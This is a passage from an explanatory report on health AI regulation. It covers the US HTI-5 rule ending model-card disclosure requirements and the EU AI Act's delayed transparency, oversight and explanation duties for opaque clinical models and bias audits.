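Both requirements are about to end. ONC finalised a new rule, HTI-5, in October 2026, and GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* gives the rule's main effective date as December 28, 2026. *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (Pennic, 2026) also reports that the rule eliminates these "model cards". The $1.55 billion in the title is the government's estimate of savings from the whole rule, which also removes 14 of the programme's 60 certification criteria.

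ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards during care, that the cost discouraged investment, and that the safety of algorithms falls under the FDA and the federal nondiscrimination rule. ONC adds in the text of the new rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), that developers will have more time to meet health care providers' technical needs.

Most of the public comments opposed removing the requirement. Some pointed out that the main users of this information are people who buy tools for a hospital or oversee their safety. This is a good objection to ONC's first argument, since an auditor may need a document even if doctors don't read it. Many decision-support tools also fall outside the FDA's device review. According to Nonalgorithmic, only the nondiscrimination rule will remain for those tools.

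A model that uses patient vectors could comply with the old rule and still be just as hard to interpret, because the attributes describe the model's origins and performance but don't explain a particular patient's risk. A hospital could have learned from this kind of information that the cost algorithm's score didn't measure illness. The information would have been less useful for the sepsis model, because a developer's figures may not hold at another hospital. Auditors can therefore use disclosures to decide what to examine, but they still have to test the model on local patients.

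From December 28, a hospital that wants the 31 attributes will have to ask for them in its contract. Nonalgorithmic recommends asking at purchase and again whenever the model changes. For a foundation model, the contract should also cover changes to the encoder, since retraining the encoder can alter every risk prediction that depends on its vectors.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets broader requirements, but most of its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them and took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates:

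- December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems on a list in the Act, which includes software for sorting emergency patients by urgency.
- August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* places medical devices in this group.

Three articles are relevant to opaque models. Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for its users, such as hospitals, to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The developer must also supply instructions that cover the system's accuracy and known risks. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it. They must be able to understand its limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly and override it. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them, including the AI's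 role in those decisions.

None of these articles requires a model whose calculation a person can follow. A hospital could argue that its doctors can interpret a calibrated 30 percent risk if they know how the developer tested the model and which patients it works badly for. Attribution charts would strengthen the argument if someone had tested whether they were faithful to the model. A model that uses patient vectors could therefore probably comply with Articles 13 and 14, although no court has yet settled how much transparency is "sufficient". Disclosure alone would not be enough, because the system must also work under human oversight and meet separate requirements for risk management and data quality.

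The right to an explanation is limited. Article 86 covers only systems on the stand-alone list, so it could apply to emergency triage software but not to a readmission model that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. It requires an explanation of the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. A hospital might tell a patient that she waited longer because the software gave her a low score, without being able to say which facts in her record lowered it. It is uncertain whether that would count as a "clear and meaningful" explanation. If the software used a point score, the hospital could show her the points she received for each fact.

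The July amendment may also make outcome audits easier. To repeat Obermeyer and colleagues' comparison, an auditor needs to know patients' race or ethnic origin, which EU data protection law treats as sensitive. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment extends the legal basis for processing some data for bias detection. Auditors could use such data to compare errors between groups in any model, including an opaque one.
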